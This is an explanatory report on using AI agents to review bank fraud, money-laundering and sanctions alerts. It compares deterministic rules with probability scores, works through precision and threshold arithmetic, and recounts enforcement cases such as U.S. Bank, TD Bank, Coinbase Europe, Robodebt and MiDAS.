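# AI agents that review fraud alerts and other exceptions: rules, probabilities and human supervision

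## How alerts and exceptions are raised and reviewed

Banks, insurers, retailers and other firms process most of their business by computer and set aside a small share for review. An exception is a case that an automated process cannot complete, or is not allowed to complete, without review. An alert is an exception raised because a transaction or customer looks like possible fraud, money laundering or a sanctions match. A reviewer decides whether to close the alert, escalate it, hold or block the payment, or report the matter to the authorities, and records the outcome, which is called the disposition. Most alerts are harmless. According to the consultancy Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking*, anti-money-laundering teams in many large banks review thousands of alerts every working day. Many banks are now exploring whether AI agents could do part of that work.

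### From event to disposition

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small gardening business pays $3,000 in cash into a US bank account on ten days out of fifteen. US banks must report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day, and people sometimes avoid the report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. The bank has a rule to detect this pattern. One of the typical filters in the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, picks out deposits of about $3,000 that add up to some $30,000 over 15 days. The gardener's deposits meet this condition, so the monitoring system raises an alert.

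At the first review, an analyst opens the customer's file and compares the deposits with the stated line of business and the turnover the bank expected. Gardeners often take cash, so if last spring's deposits looked the same, the analyst closes the alert. If something does not fit, the alert becomes a case. An investigator then goes through the account history, related accounts and public sources such as news reports, and writes up the findings with a recommendation. One person or a committee makes the final decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report, which US financial institutions must send to the authorities about suspected crime. In a small bank, one employee may do several of these jobs.

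Most of the work happens between the alert and the report. A 2024 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, put the average work behind one report at 21.41 hours, about ten times the official estimate. The institute has an interest in a high number, but the official estimate leaves out reviewing alerts and building cases, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. Those are the steps an agent would take over.

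### Card and payment fraud

The first check on a card payment has to finish while the shopper waits, within about a hundred milliseconds according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022). That leaves time only for simple rules and for models that use little beyond the payment's own data. To avoid blocking honest customers, this stage favours accurate blocks over catching every fraud, so it misses much of it. A slower stage then compares completed payments with the cardholder's history, and investigators review its alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud. In the real system that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the others took up to a week or ten days.

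*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the system first sends the alert to the customer, and fraud specialists take over if the customer doesn't answer. An investigation consists mainly of gathering evidence, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), and the result usually goes back into the detection system as a new rule or training data.

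Card fraud is unusual among these problems because firms tend to learn of it without having to investigate. Nguyen and colleagues observe that cardholders notice strange charges and report them, sometimes weeks later. Online shops also hear of fraud from card issuers, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists these reports alongside investigators' own findings as a source of labels. Reports from cardholders and issuers reveal fraud that raised no alert, so a firm can estimate how much its rules and reviewers missed.

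### Money laundering

A laundered payment takes no money from a cardholder, so nobody complains. Reviewing suspected laundering is also slower. A US bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under the FFIEC manual, that period starts only once a review has found the activity suspicious, not when the alert is raised. Suspicion is enough to file, and the bank does not have to confirm the underlying crime. The manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment".

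After filing a report, the bank seldom learns whether its suspicion was right. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, and nearly nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports. But a bank would want to know what share of reports lead to anything, which these figures don't show. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect such data, so FinCEN cannot give banks comprehensive feedback, as ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial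 Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony to Congress for the Bank Policy Institute, Court (2026) says that even bank examiners may not know how the reports are used, and that penalties for omissions push banks to file too much.

The best public count of alerts, the reports they lead to and law enforcement follow-up dates from 2017. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* study, 19 large US banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This understates how often reports are used, since investigators can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, but an inquiry is often the only sign a bank gets that its report was used.

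*AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that suspicious activity reports often contain unverified or subjective suspicions, and that each bank sees only its own part of the payment network. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes confirmed reports as few and months late. A bank that tests a model or an agent against its past dispositions therefore measures agreement with its own analysts, who may have been wrong. Banks may also keep fewer written records in future. Under guidance that the Federal Reserve and other US agencies issued in October 2025, they need not separately review the customer after a filing or, as Court notes, document a decision not to file.

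### Sanctions screening

Sanctions law forbids dealings with listed people, companies and governments, and banks enforce it largely by comparing names. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines screening as comparing one string of text with another. Exact comparison would miss variant spellings and transliterations, so the software uses fuzzy matching, which also accepts names that are close in spelling, pattern or sound. An alert therefore means that two pieces of text are alike, which in the group's view does not by itself indicate sanctions risk.

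The reviewer checks whether the two names belong to the same person, using a date of birth, an address or a nationality. Often the payment message includes none of these. According to OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025), a screener may have only a name and perhaps a country of residence, and must still investigate partial matches. Banks commonly screen cross-border payments before completing them, so flagged payments are held until the reviewer decides. Some banks also require a second person to approve the decision.

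If the match is true, the bank must freeze the funds or reject the payment, depending on the sanctions programme, unless an exemption or licence allows the payment. It must report either action within 10 business days, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a guide from the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. Liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a bank that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was breaking the rules. The maximum fine under the main statute was $377,700 per violation in January 2025, though OFAC counts a sound compliance programme in the bank's favour. Money-laundering supervision is more lenient, since the FFIEC manual acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit transaction.

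Strict liability gives banks reason to set their filters wide. In the Bank Policy Institute study, the median rate of true matches from screening payments and accounts was 0.00004%, or four in ten million, and some banks had no true customer matches. Wide filters can still miss some blocked companies, because US law also blocks any company at least half owned by listed persons, even if the company's own name is not on a list.

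### The same pattern elsewhere

Much office work outside financial crime follows the same sequence. When an invoice does not match its purchase order, an accounts department holds it until a clerk finds out why. An insurer pays routine claims automatically and sends unusual ones to an adjuster. A payment that fails because of a wrong account number goes to a queue, where staff repair it or send it back.

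### Rules, scores and agents

A deterministic rule is a written condition that always gives the same result for the same input, such as "alert if cash deposits exceed $30,000 in 15 days". Most money-laundering monitoring still uses such rules, according to Östman and colleagues.

A probabilistic system uses a statistical model to produce a score that ranks cases by risk or estimates a probability. A trained model can return the same score every time for the same input and still count as probabilistic, because of what the score means. *ARMS* (2020) gives the usual form for fraud, in which the model takes the features of a transaction, *x*, and returns a number between 0 and 1. This number typically stands for P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability of fraud given those features. Rules then turn the score into an action, for example by accepting every transaction that scores below a threshold of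 0.5. Several rules may fire at once and specify contradictory actions, so each rule has a priority. In practice, scores and rules are mostly used together.

A reviewing agent usually starts work after an alert has been raised. It is built on a language model, a kind of AI that reads and writes text. It uses software tools to look up evidence, then recommends or records a decision on the alert. In the gardener's case, it would read the customer file, compare this spring's account activity with last spring's, and draft the reasons for closing the alert.

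The word "supervised" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In machine learning, a supervised model is one that learned from labelled examples, such as past transactions marked as fraud or not fraud. RegTech Analyst's *Wolfsberg calls for smarter suspicious activity monitoring* uses the word in this sense when it contrasts supervised models, which need clear examples, with unsupervised ones, which look for behaviour nobody has seen before. The other meaning is oversight by people. *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, from the consultancy McKinsey, uses this meaning when it has one practitioner "supervise" 20 or more agents. Here, supervision always means oversight by people. A supervisor may approve each output before it takes effect (a human in the loop) or monitor a system that acts alone and step in when needed (a human on the loop).

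### Precision, recall and a worked example

In this invented example, a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 250 are truly suspicious. Its rules raise 10,000 alerts, and 200 of those are truly suspicious.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly suspicious | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Harmless | 9,800 | 989,950 | 999,750 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of truly suspicious cases that the rules catch, here 200 of 250, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are truly suspicious, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. The rules help, since one in 50 alerts is suspicious, compared with one in 4,000 transactions overall. Reviewers still spend nearly all their time on harmless cases. An analyst who closed every alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time but would miss all 200 suspicious cases.

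The term "false positive rate" has two meanings. In statistics it means the share of harmless cases that a test flags, here 9,800 of 999,750, or about 1%. In the compliance industry it usually means the share of alerts that are false, which is 98% for the same rules on the same day. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) compares a model that has "false positives below 3%" with rule-based systems that have more than 95%. If the first figure is a share of harmless transactions and the second a share of alerts, the invented rules above would fit both descriptions.

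A real bank also cannot fill in the whole table. It can estimate precision, because somebody reviews the alerts, but the 50 missed cases lie among 990,000 transactions that nobody examined. *FAA Framework* recommends random sampling to find fraud that existing models miss. This is sound advice, but it requires many reviews at these rates, since a random sample of 10,000 unflagged transactions would contain only about 0.5 suspicious cases on average.

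### The argument for replacement

Vendors and consultants present agents as the next stage in a natural progression. *The third era of alert adjudication*, by the research firm Chartis Research and Silent Eight, which sells such agents, describes a move from manual review to scoring systems and then to automated decisions with explanations. McKinsey would keep people for oversight, coaching and the hardest exceptions, typically less than 15 to 20% of the total, and expects productivity gains of 200 to 2,000%. The serious argument underlying these sales figures is that firms should replace fixed rules and human reviewers with probability estimates and agents under human supervision. It has five premises.

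1. **Rules send reviewers mostly harmless cases and miss what they were not written for.** In the worked example these are the 9,800 false alerts and the 50 missed cases.
2. **Estimated probabilities sort cases better.** With the same 10,000 reviews, a bank that ranks transactions by score would find more than 200 of the 250, or it would find the same 200 with fewer reviews.
3. **An agent reviews a case at least as well as an analyst.** Given the same alert and the same records, it reaches the right disposition at least as often.
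4. **People can find and correct its mistakes.** If the agent closes one of the 200 truly suspicious alerts, a supervisor notices in time to do something about it.
5. **The firm can explain its decisions and answer for them.** Deloitte calls this the harder question: whether the institution could "explain, evidence and defend those decisions if challenged".

A firm that accepts only the claims about rules and probabilities has a reason to change how it raises alerts, but it can keep its analysts reviewing them. The decision to have an agent review alerts instead depends on how accurate the agent is. Letting the agent close cases on its own also depends on whether people can catch its errors and whether the firm can account for the result.

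## Deterministic rules: what they guarantee and how they fail

At many banks, most of what rules flag is harmless, and the rules miss whatever nobody wrote them to find. The case for replacing rules starts from these two problems. But some of the largest monitoring failures on public record had other causes. One bank suppressed alerts that its rules would have raised, another did not apply its rules to most of its payments, and a crypto exchange implemented its rules with faulty code. An agent that reviews alerts would have helped in some of these cases but not in others.

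### A rule written out

A detection rule takes a customer's records and returns yes or no. Its author has to specify which records count, over what period, how to combine them and what value triggers the alert. A rule against structuring could read:

> For each customer *c* and each day *d*, let N(*c*, *d*) be the number of cash deposits of at least $8,000 and at most $10,000 into any of the customer's accounts from day *d* − 6 to day *d*. Raise an alert if N(*c*, *d*) ≥ 3.

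The upper limit is $10,000 rather than $9,999 because a deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no cash report. Three deposits of $9,500 on Monday, Wednesday and Friday raise an alert. The gardener's ten deposits of $3,000 total slightly more but don't raise one, so a different rule is needed to catch them.

Even for this short rule, a programmer must decide whether a deposit into a joint account counts for both holders, and whether cash paid into a machine late on Sunday belongs to Sunday or Monday. Because the seven-day window moves forward one day at a time, the same three deposits would raise an alert on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, so the bank needs a second rule to suppress repeats.

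People can also evade any fixed threshold. Someone who learns the $8,000 figure can deposit $7,900 every day, or $55,300 a week, without triggering the rule. A rule on weekly totals would catch this, but not if the depositor spreads the money over accounts in other people's names. Banks keep their thresholds confidential for this reason, but their staff know them, and a patient criminal can find them by trial and error.

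### Deterministic, understandable, correct and fair

People who call rules "transparent" or "objective" often treat four different properties as one. Writing something as a rule guarantees only that it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. A rule is understandable if a person can predict and explain its result in a given case. It is correct if the code carries out the written rule and the written rule fits the law and the facts. It is fair if people in similar positions get similar treatment and nobody bears a burden without good reason.

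Applying the same threshold to every customer can look fair but work badly. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted as part of its guilty plea, describes how the bank applied the same dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company as to a sole trader. A threshold high enough to suit the large company will miss most of what the sole trader could do wrong, while one low enough to suit the sole trader will flag the large company constantly.

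Rules that are simple individually tend to become harder to understand together as their number grows. Suppose a bank has three. Rule A is the structuring rule above. Rule B raises an alert on any transfer abroad of more than $50,000. Rule C blocks new alerts on a customer who has had one in the past 90 days, so that analysts do not review the same person twice. In January a shopkeeper deposits the Christmas takings, rule A raises an alert, and an analyst rightly closes it. In March a thief takes over the account and sends $400,000 abroad. The transfer meets the condition in rule B, but rule C blocks the alert because the shopkeeper's harmless deposits raised one two months earlier.

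U.S. Bank had a rule like C. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a limited review of three of the bank's detection rules in 2013 concluded that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The rule suppressed alerts even when the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report.

A system of forty rules, each of which can fire or not, has 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion, before anyone adds exclusions and priorities. It still gives the same result for the same input, and an engineer can trace any single case through it afterwards. But nobody can understand the whole system at once, or predict how changing one rule will affect the others without running it.

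### How banks tune a rule

A bank has no theory for setting the figures of three deposits, $8,000 and seven days, so it picks starting values and adjusts them by sampling both cases that meet the rule and cases that don't.

Suppose a rule raises an alert when cash deposits exceed $30,000 in 15 days. To test the threshold, the bank samples 200 alerts with totals between $30,000 and $33,000, and 200 customers with totals between $27,000 and $30,000, who raised no alert. Investigators review all 400 in the same way, ideally without knowing which ones raised an alert. If they would report two of the cases above the threshold and one below it, the bank can raise the threshold and miss few reportable cases. If they would report 40 above and 30 below, the threshold is too high, since 15% of the customers sampled just under it warranted a report. The best threshold depends on the costs of a review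 and of a missed case.

When investigators find nothing in a sample of *n* cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. For 200 cases that is 1.5%, so the rule could be missing as many as 750 of 50,000 customers just below the threshold. The sample also tests only the area near one threshold, and the structuring rule has several. It does not test kinds of payment that no rule covers.

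A bank can also limit tuning to changes that don't increase alerts. For its rules on high-risk countries, TD Bank's executives approved only threshold changes that would have no impact or would reduce false alerts. Such tuning saves reviewers' time whether or not it helps find more crime.

### The case for keeping rules

The strongest reason to keep rules is that they can be tested exactly. To check the structuring rule, a tester enters deposits of $7,999.99, $8,000, $10,000 and $10,000.01, then tries two deposits instead of three, and then three with the last one day too late. A few dozen such cases cover every point at which the result should change. A statistical model with hundreds of inputs has far too many such points to list.

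If a bank has kept each version of a rule with its dates, it can also show an examiner which version was in force on a given day and run that day's transactions through it again. To do this, the bank needs an archive of the data as well as the rule. For instance, a rule that refers to a list of high-risk countries can only be rerun with the list as it stood that day.

The same property lets a bank repair past mistakes, even when its monitoring was poor. After regulators intervened, U.S. Bank reran 1.7 billion account transactions and two smaller sets under better settings, and got a definite list of more than 24,000 alerts that it should have reviewed years before.

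Simple rules also need less specialist oversight. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes them from its definition of a model when they are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

### Rules that the law fixes

Some rules are set by law, so a bank cannot replace them with a model. US banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within 15 days. Even if a model estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a supermarket's takings are criminal, the bank must file a report unless the customer qualifies for an exemption.

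The ban on dealing with people on a sanctions list works similarly. An estimate can help a bank decide whether its customer is the person on the list. Once the bank knows they are the same person, it may not make the payment, even if the risk score is low.

US law makes structuring transactions to evade reporting an offence in itself, and treats such transactions as suspicious. A bank needs both the $10,000 reporting rule, which it can apply without judging intent, and suspicious activity reports, which depend on that judgement.

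A fixed rule, such as a cash threshold that triggers a report, can guarantee that a bank files the report but not that the bank fills it in correctly. From July 2014 to May 2015, U.S. Bank filed about 5,000 cash reports with incomplete or inaccurate information. TD Bank filed more than 500, covering over $400 million, that did not name Da Ying Sze, the money launderer who was bringing in the cash.

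### U.S. Bank: alerts capped to fit the staff

Enforcement cases are a biased sample of rule failures, because regulators punish neglect and would seldom fine a firm whose well-maintained rule missed a new scheme. But these cases come with admitted facts and internal documents, which are otherwise hard to get.

From at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank configured its monitoring software to produce a set number of alerts each month. It also capped the alerts from the six of its 22 rules that raised the most. Such caps weaken the main guarantee of a rule, which is that the same facts always give the same result. The same deposits could raise an alert in a quiet month and none in a busy one, because the result also depends on what other customers do.

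U.S. Bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. As late as 2012 it had 30 investigators for more than $340 billion in assets. In November 2011, its own staff concluded that half of the transactions they had sampled just below the limits over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's 2017 survey filed a report for about one alert in 25. The two figures come from different years and different kinds of sample, but the gap is very large, and U.S. Bank was discarding alerts that were more likely to lead to a report than those most banks review.

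Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012. It later reviewed the suppressed alerts from only part of the period and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity.

In February 2018 FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million against the bank. Penalties from all the agencies involved totaled $613 million, according to *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), by the law firm Paul, Weiss. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000.

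This was a staffing failure, and it is the case where a reviewing agent would have helped most. A check of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100. Even a mediocre agent would have improved on that, since a bank has little reason to cap reviews when they are cheap.

The reason for doubt is the bank's managers, who knew about the problem for years, tried to hide the caps from their regulator, and could have afforded more investigators. The employee who ran the monitoring software also wrote its validation reports, which a colleague read through and signed. He told the colleague "you are sufficient", and the bank paid for an independent check only when a regulator forced it to. The same managers would have decided how many alerts the agent saw and who tested its work.

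### TD Bank: payments that no rule covered

TD Bank's rules missed far more, mainly because its automated system monitored only about 8% of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank excluded all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries US payroll and direct debits), most cheques, and transfers between its own accounts. That left 14.6 billion transactions unmonitored, worth $18.3 trillion.

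The bank added no new rules from at least 2014 until late 2022, and removed at least nine. In 2011 it switched off several rules on large cash movements by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off for eleven years. Two money laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars during that time without triggering alerts. When a colleague asked in 2021 what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, a manager in the anti-money-laundering department answered "easy target" and mentioned the old rules.

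Where the bank did extend a rule, it sometimes chose thresholds that the added payments could rarely or never reach. In August 2020 it added payments made through Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, to two rules designed for wire transfers. These raised an alert when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so Zelle payments alone could never meet the first condition, and could meet the second only if a customer used over 90% of the 30-day limit in five days. The bank nevertheless told its regulator that it had Zelle under "scenario based monitoring".

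Sampling below the threshold would have exposed this quickly. In February 2018, while discussing the U.S. Bank case, a senior compliance executive told an internal committee that TD Bank tested below the threshold of every rule. By then the bank had effectively stopped such testing, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested one of about 40 rules this way.

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion, and the OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, fined it $450 million.

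The case supports the complaint that rules detect only what they were written to detect. But the bank's employees had identified the gaps and proposed rules to close them, and executives who wanted flat budgets rejected the proposals. A statistical model that received the same 8% of transactions would also have missed the payments outside that 8%.

An agent reviewing alerts would not have caught the missing payments either, because they raised no alerts. It could have cleared some of the bank's backlog. It might also have made use of the internal reports in 2020 that repeatedly listed Sze's network among the biggest outliers for bank cheques, which the one executive who received them did not read carefully. But somebody would have had to assign it to read management reports as well as review alerts.

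### Coinbase Europe: code that did not match the rule

Coinbase Europe, the Irish arm of the crypto exchange, had 21 rules for spotting high-risk activity. Five of them compared the blockchain addresses in a transaction with lists of suspect addresses, such as those linked to ransomware. The written rules were sensible, but three configuration faults caused the system to miss some addresses that were on the lists. According to Banking Dive, Coinbase said the code overlooked wallet addresses containing certain special characters.

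According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), the faults dated from October 2020. Coinbase's American sister company, which ran the system, found the first in August 2021 and the other two in April 2022, and fixed each within about three weeks. In the year up to the last repair, the system failed to screen 30.4 million of Coinbase Europe's transactions properly. They were worth about €176 billion and made up 31% of the total.

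Exact testing, which rules make possible, can find this kind of fault in an afternoon, but only if someone runs the test. A tester sends a transaction involving a listed address through the system, checks that an alert appears, and repeats this for each format an address can take.

The sister company then ran the old transactions through the corrected rules, which picked out 255,125 for analysis and eventually 184,790 for full review. That list was ready by the end of August 2022. Reviewers started in May 2023 and finished in March 2025. They found grounds for 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, about 1% of the number of transactions first picked out. So even when the rules worked, nearly everything they flagged led to no report, as expected from the first premise.

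In November 2025 the central bank fined Coinbase Europe €21.5 million, after a settlement discount. It objected to the slow review as well as the faulty monitoring, because reports that arrive years late are less useful to the police.

An agent reviewing alerts could not have noticed the coding error, because the affected transactions raised no alerts under those rules. It could have shortened the later review, but not the nine months that passed before that review began. A faster reviewer also would not have solved Coinbase Europe's problem with outsourcing. The company remained legally responsible for the monitoring it had outsourced, but according to the central bank it did not grasp the full scale of the fault until late 2023.

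### Robodebt and MiDAS: rules that were wrong from the start

In the two public cases below, the software worked roughly as its designers intended, but the design was wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. The system divided the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

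In a hypothetical case, someone works for half a year and earns A$26,000, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Income after averaging | Income reported to the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none required |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 |

The person reported everything truthfully, but the system still calculated A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits. Under Robodebt, the person then had to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years later, and owed a debt if the explanation did not arrive.

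The method was deterministic and simple enough for anyone to repeat on paper. It gave the right income only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, and few welfare recipients do. An analysis of government data for the royal commission into the scheme, summarised on Austaxpolicy, looked at recipients who had earnings. It found that income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and 5 to 10% of parents. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had fortnights that differed from their average by over A$200.

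These figures measure how often the assumption failed, which is not quite the share of people who owed nothing, because someone with irregular earnings could still have been overpaid. The courts did not need to decide who had been overpaid, because the government admitted that it had no legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, records unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, of which the government collected about A$751 million. The government kept using the method despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against it.

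The Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement of A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but found little evidence that ministers or officials had known it was unlawful. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a further A$475 million in compensation, in a settlement that also covered a claim of misfeasance in public office.

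A reviewing agent with the same records would have had the same yearly total and no way to recover the fortnightly figures. At best it could have declined to raise a debt without payslips, which a one-line rule could also have done. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This is a better remedy because it takes advantage of the fact that outsiders can inspect rules. An outsider who tried the calculation on one seasonal worker would have seen the flaw.

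Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system compared benefit claims with employers' wage records, and in many cases spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. It sent questionnaires about the discrepancies, often to online accounts that people had stopped using, and recorded fraud when it got no reply. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state settled for $20 million.

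The agency's own review, completed in 2017, found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong. An earlier, partial review had put the figure at 93%. Employees had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were also wrong, so the agency wrongly accused thousands of claimants of fraud even with people involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between their error rates does not measure exactly what the employees contributed.

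## Probability scores and the choice of a threshold

Only about 15% of the fraud findings that Michigan's unemployment agency left entirely to its MiDAS software were correct. If the agency had first checked a few hundred of these findings, it could have given each new case a fraud probability of about 15%. That is enough to justify asking more questions, but not imposing a penalty.

Statistical models produce such probabilities for every transaction. The second premise of the argument for replacement is that these estimates sort cases better than rules do, and the published evidence mostly supports it. But a firm still has to decide what to do with a case scored at 15% or 1%, and that depends on how much its mistakes cost and who pays for them.

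### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank cases well but give them the wrong probabilities, or give well-calibrated probabilities but rank cases badly. If a model ranks payments perfectly and all its scores are then divided by ten, the order stays the same but every probability is wrong. If a bank instead gives every payment in the worked example a score of 0.025%, the overall rate of suspicious transactions, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to review. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a language model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence.

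The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen suspicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A lower Brier score is better, and bad calibration raises it.

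Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, trained models on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, to predict which transactions the bank would report to the authorities. When they left out of the training data the alerts that the bank had investigated but not reported, the AUC fell only from 0.907 to 0.852, but the Brier score worsened from 0.025 to 0.340. The bank had reported about 3% of the test transactions, so guessing 3% every time would have scored 0.029. The model trained without those alerts still ranked transactions fairly well, but its probabilities were far worse than that constant guess.

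A bank that can review only a fixed number of cases needs just their ranking, since its analysts can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. It needs calibrated probabilities when it weighs the risk in each case against a cost in dollars.

Developers can often correct poor calibration after training a model. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) notes that random forests, which combine many decision trees, frequently give miscalibrated probabilities, and uses a separate set of labelled cases to correct them. One of its methods, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the share of positives among cases with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never receives a lower probability.

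Fraud is rare, so developers train models on samples that contain far more of it than real payments do, which is a common cause of bad calibration. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a correction for samples that differ from real payments only in their share of fraud. It converts the model's score p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies them by the odds of fraud in real payments, and divides by the odds of fraud in the sample. For example, a score of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. If half the sample was fraud but only one real payment in 4,000 is, the corrected odds are 9 to 3,999, or a probability of about 0.22%.

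### The cost of holding and of letting through

Let p be the calibrated probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss from a missed fraud and c the cost of holding a good payment. Letting the payment through costs p × L on average, and holding it costs (1 − p) × c. Holding is cheaper when

> p × L > (1 − p) × c

Moving everything that contains p to the left gives p × (c + L) > c, so the bank should hold the payment when

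> p > c / (c + L)

With L = $2,000 and c = $20, the threshold is 20 / 2,020, or about 1%. The bank should therefore hold a payment that has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, because the average cost is $40 if the bank lets it through and $19.60 if the bank holds it.

Elkan proves the general form of this rule and uses card payments as an example, in which refusing a good payment also costs $20. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, so the threshold changes with the amount. For a $50 payment, the simple rule above gives a threshold of 29%. A threshold of 50%, which standard learning methods use implicitly, is right only if a missed fraud and a wrongful hold cost the same.

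A firm can also choose a threshold to keep errors within a limit, such as blocking at most 1% of good customers. There may be no useful threshold that meets the limit. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the system exceeded a 1% limit in two of three runs, blocking 1.5% and 1.9% of legitimate sessions. Many of those sessions shared the highest possible score, so the only stricter threshold would have blocked nothing.

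### When a review is worth its cost

A system can also decline to decide a case and pass it on, which researchers call the reject option. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for doing so, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version. For payments, the cases the system doesn't decide go to a reviewer.

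Suppose that a review costs r and is always correct. Reviewing a payment is cheaper than letting it through when r < p × L, or p > r / L. It is cheaper than holding the payment outright when r < (1 − p) × c, or p < 1 − r / c. At r = $5, review is the cheapest option when p is between 0.25% and 75%. If an agent cuts the cost to $0.50, the range widens to 0.025%–97.5%. In the worked example, one transaction in 4,000 (0.025%) is suspicious, so at $0.50 per review the bank could review every payment and break even.

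Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer misses a share m of the frauds and wrongly holds a share f of the good payments, the average cost of a review rises to

> r + p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × c

Comparing this with the cost of letting through and the cost of holding gives a new range in which review pays:

> (r + f × c) / ((1 − m) × L + f × c) < p < ((1 − f) × c − r) / ((1 − f) × c + m × L)

The error rates in this table are invented.

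| Cost of a review | Frauds missed | Good payments wrongly held | Review pays between |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0% | 0% | 0.25% and 75% |
| $0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0.025% and 97.5% |
| $5 | 10% | 5% | 0.33% and 6.4% |
| $0.50 | 10% | 5% | 0.083% and 8.4% |
| $0.50 | 30% | 10% | 0.18% and 2.8% |

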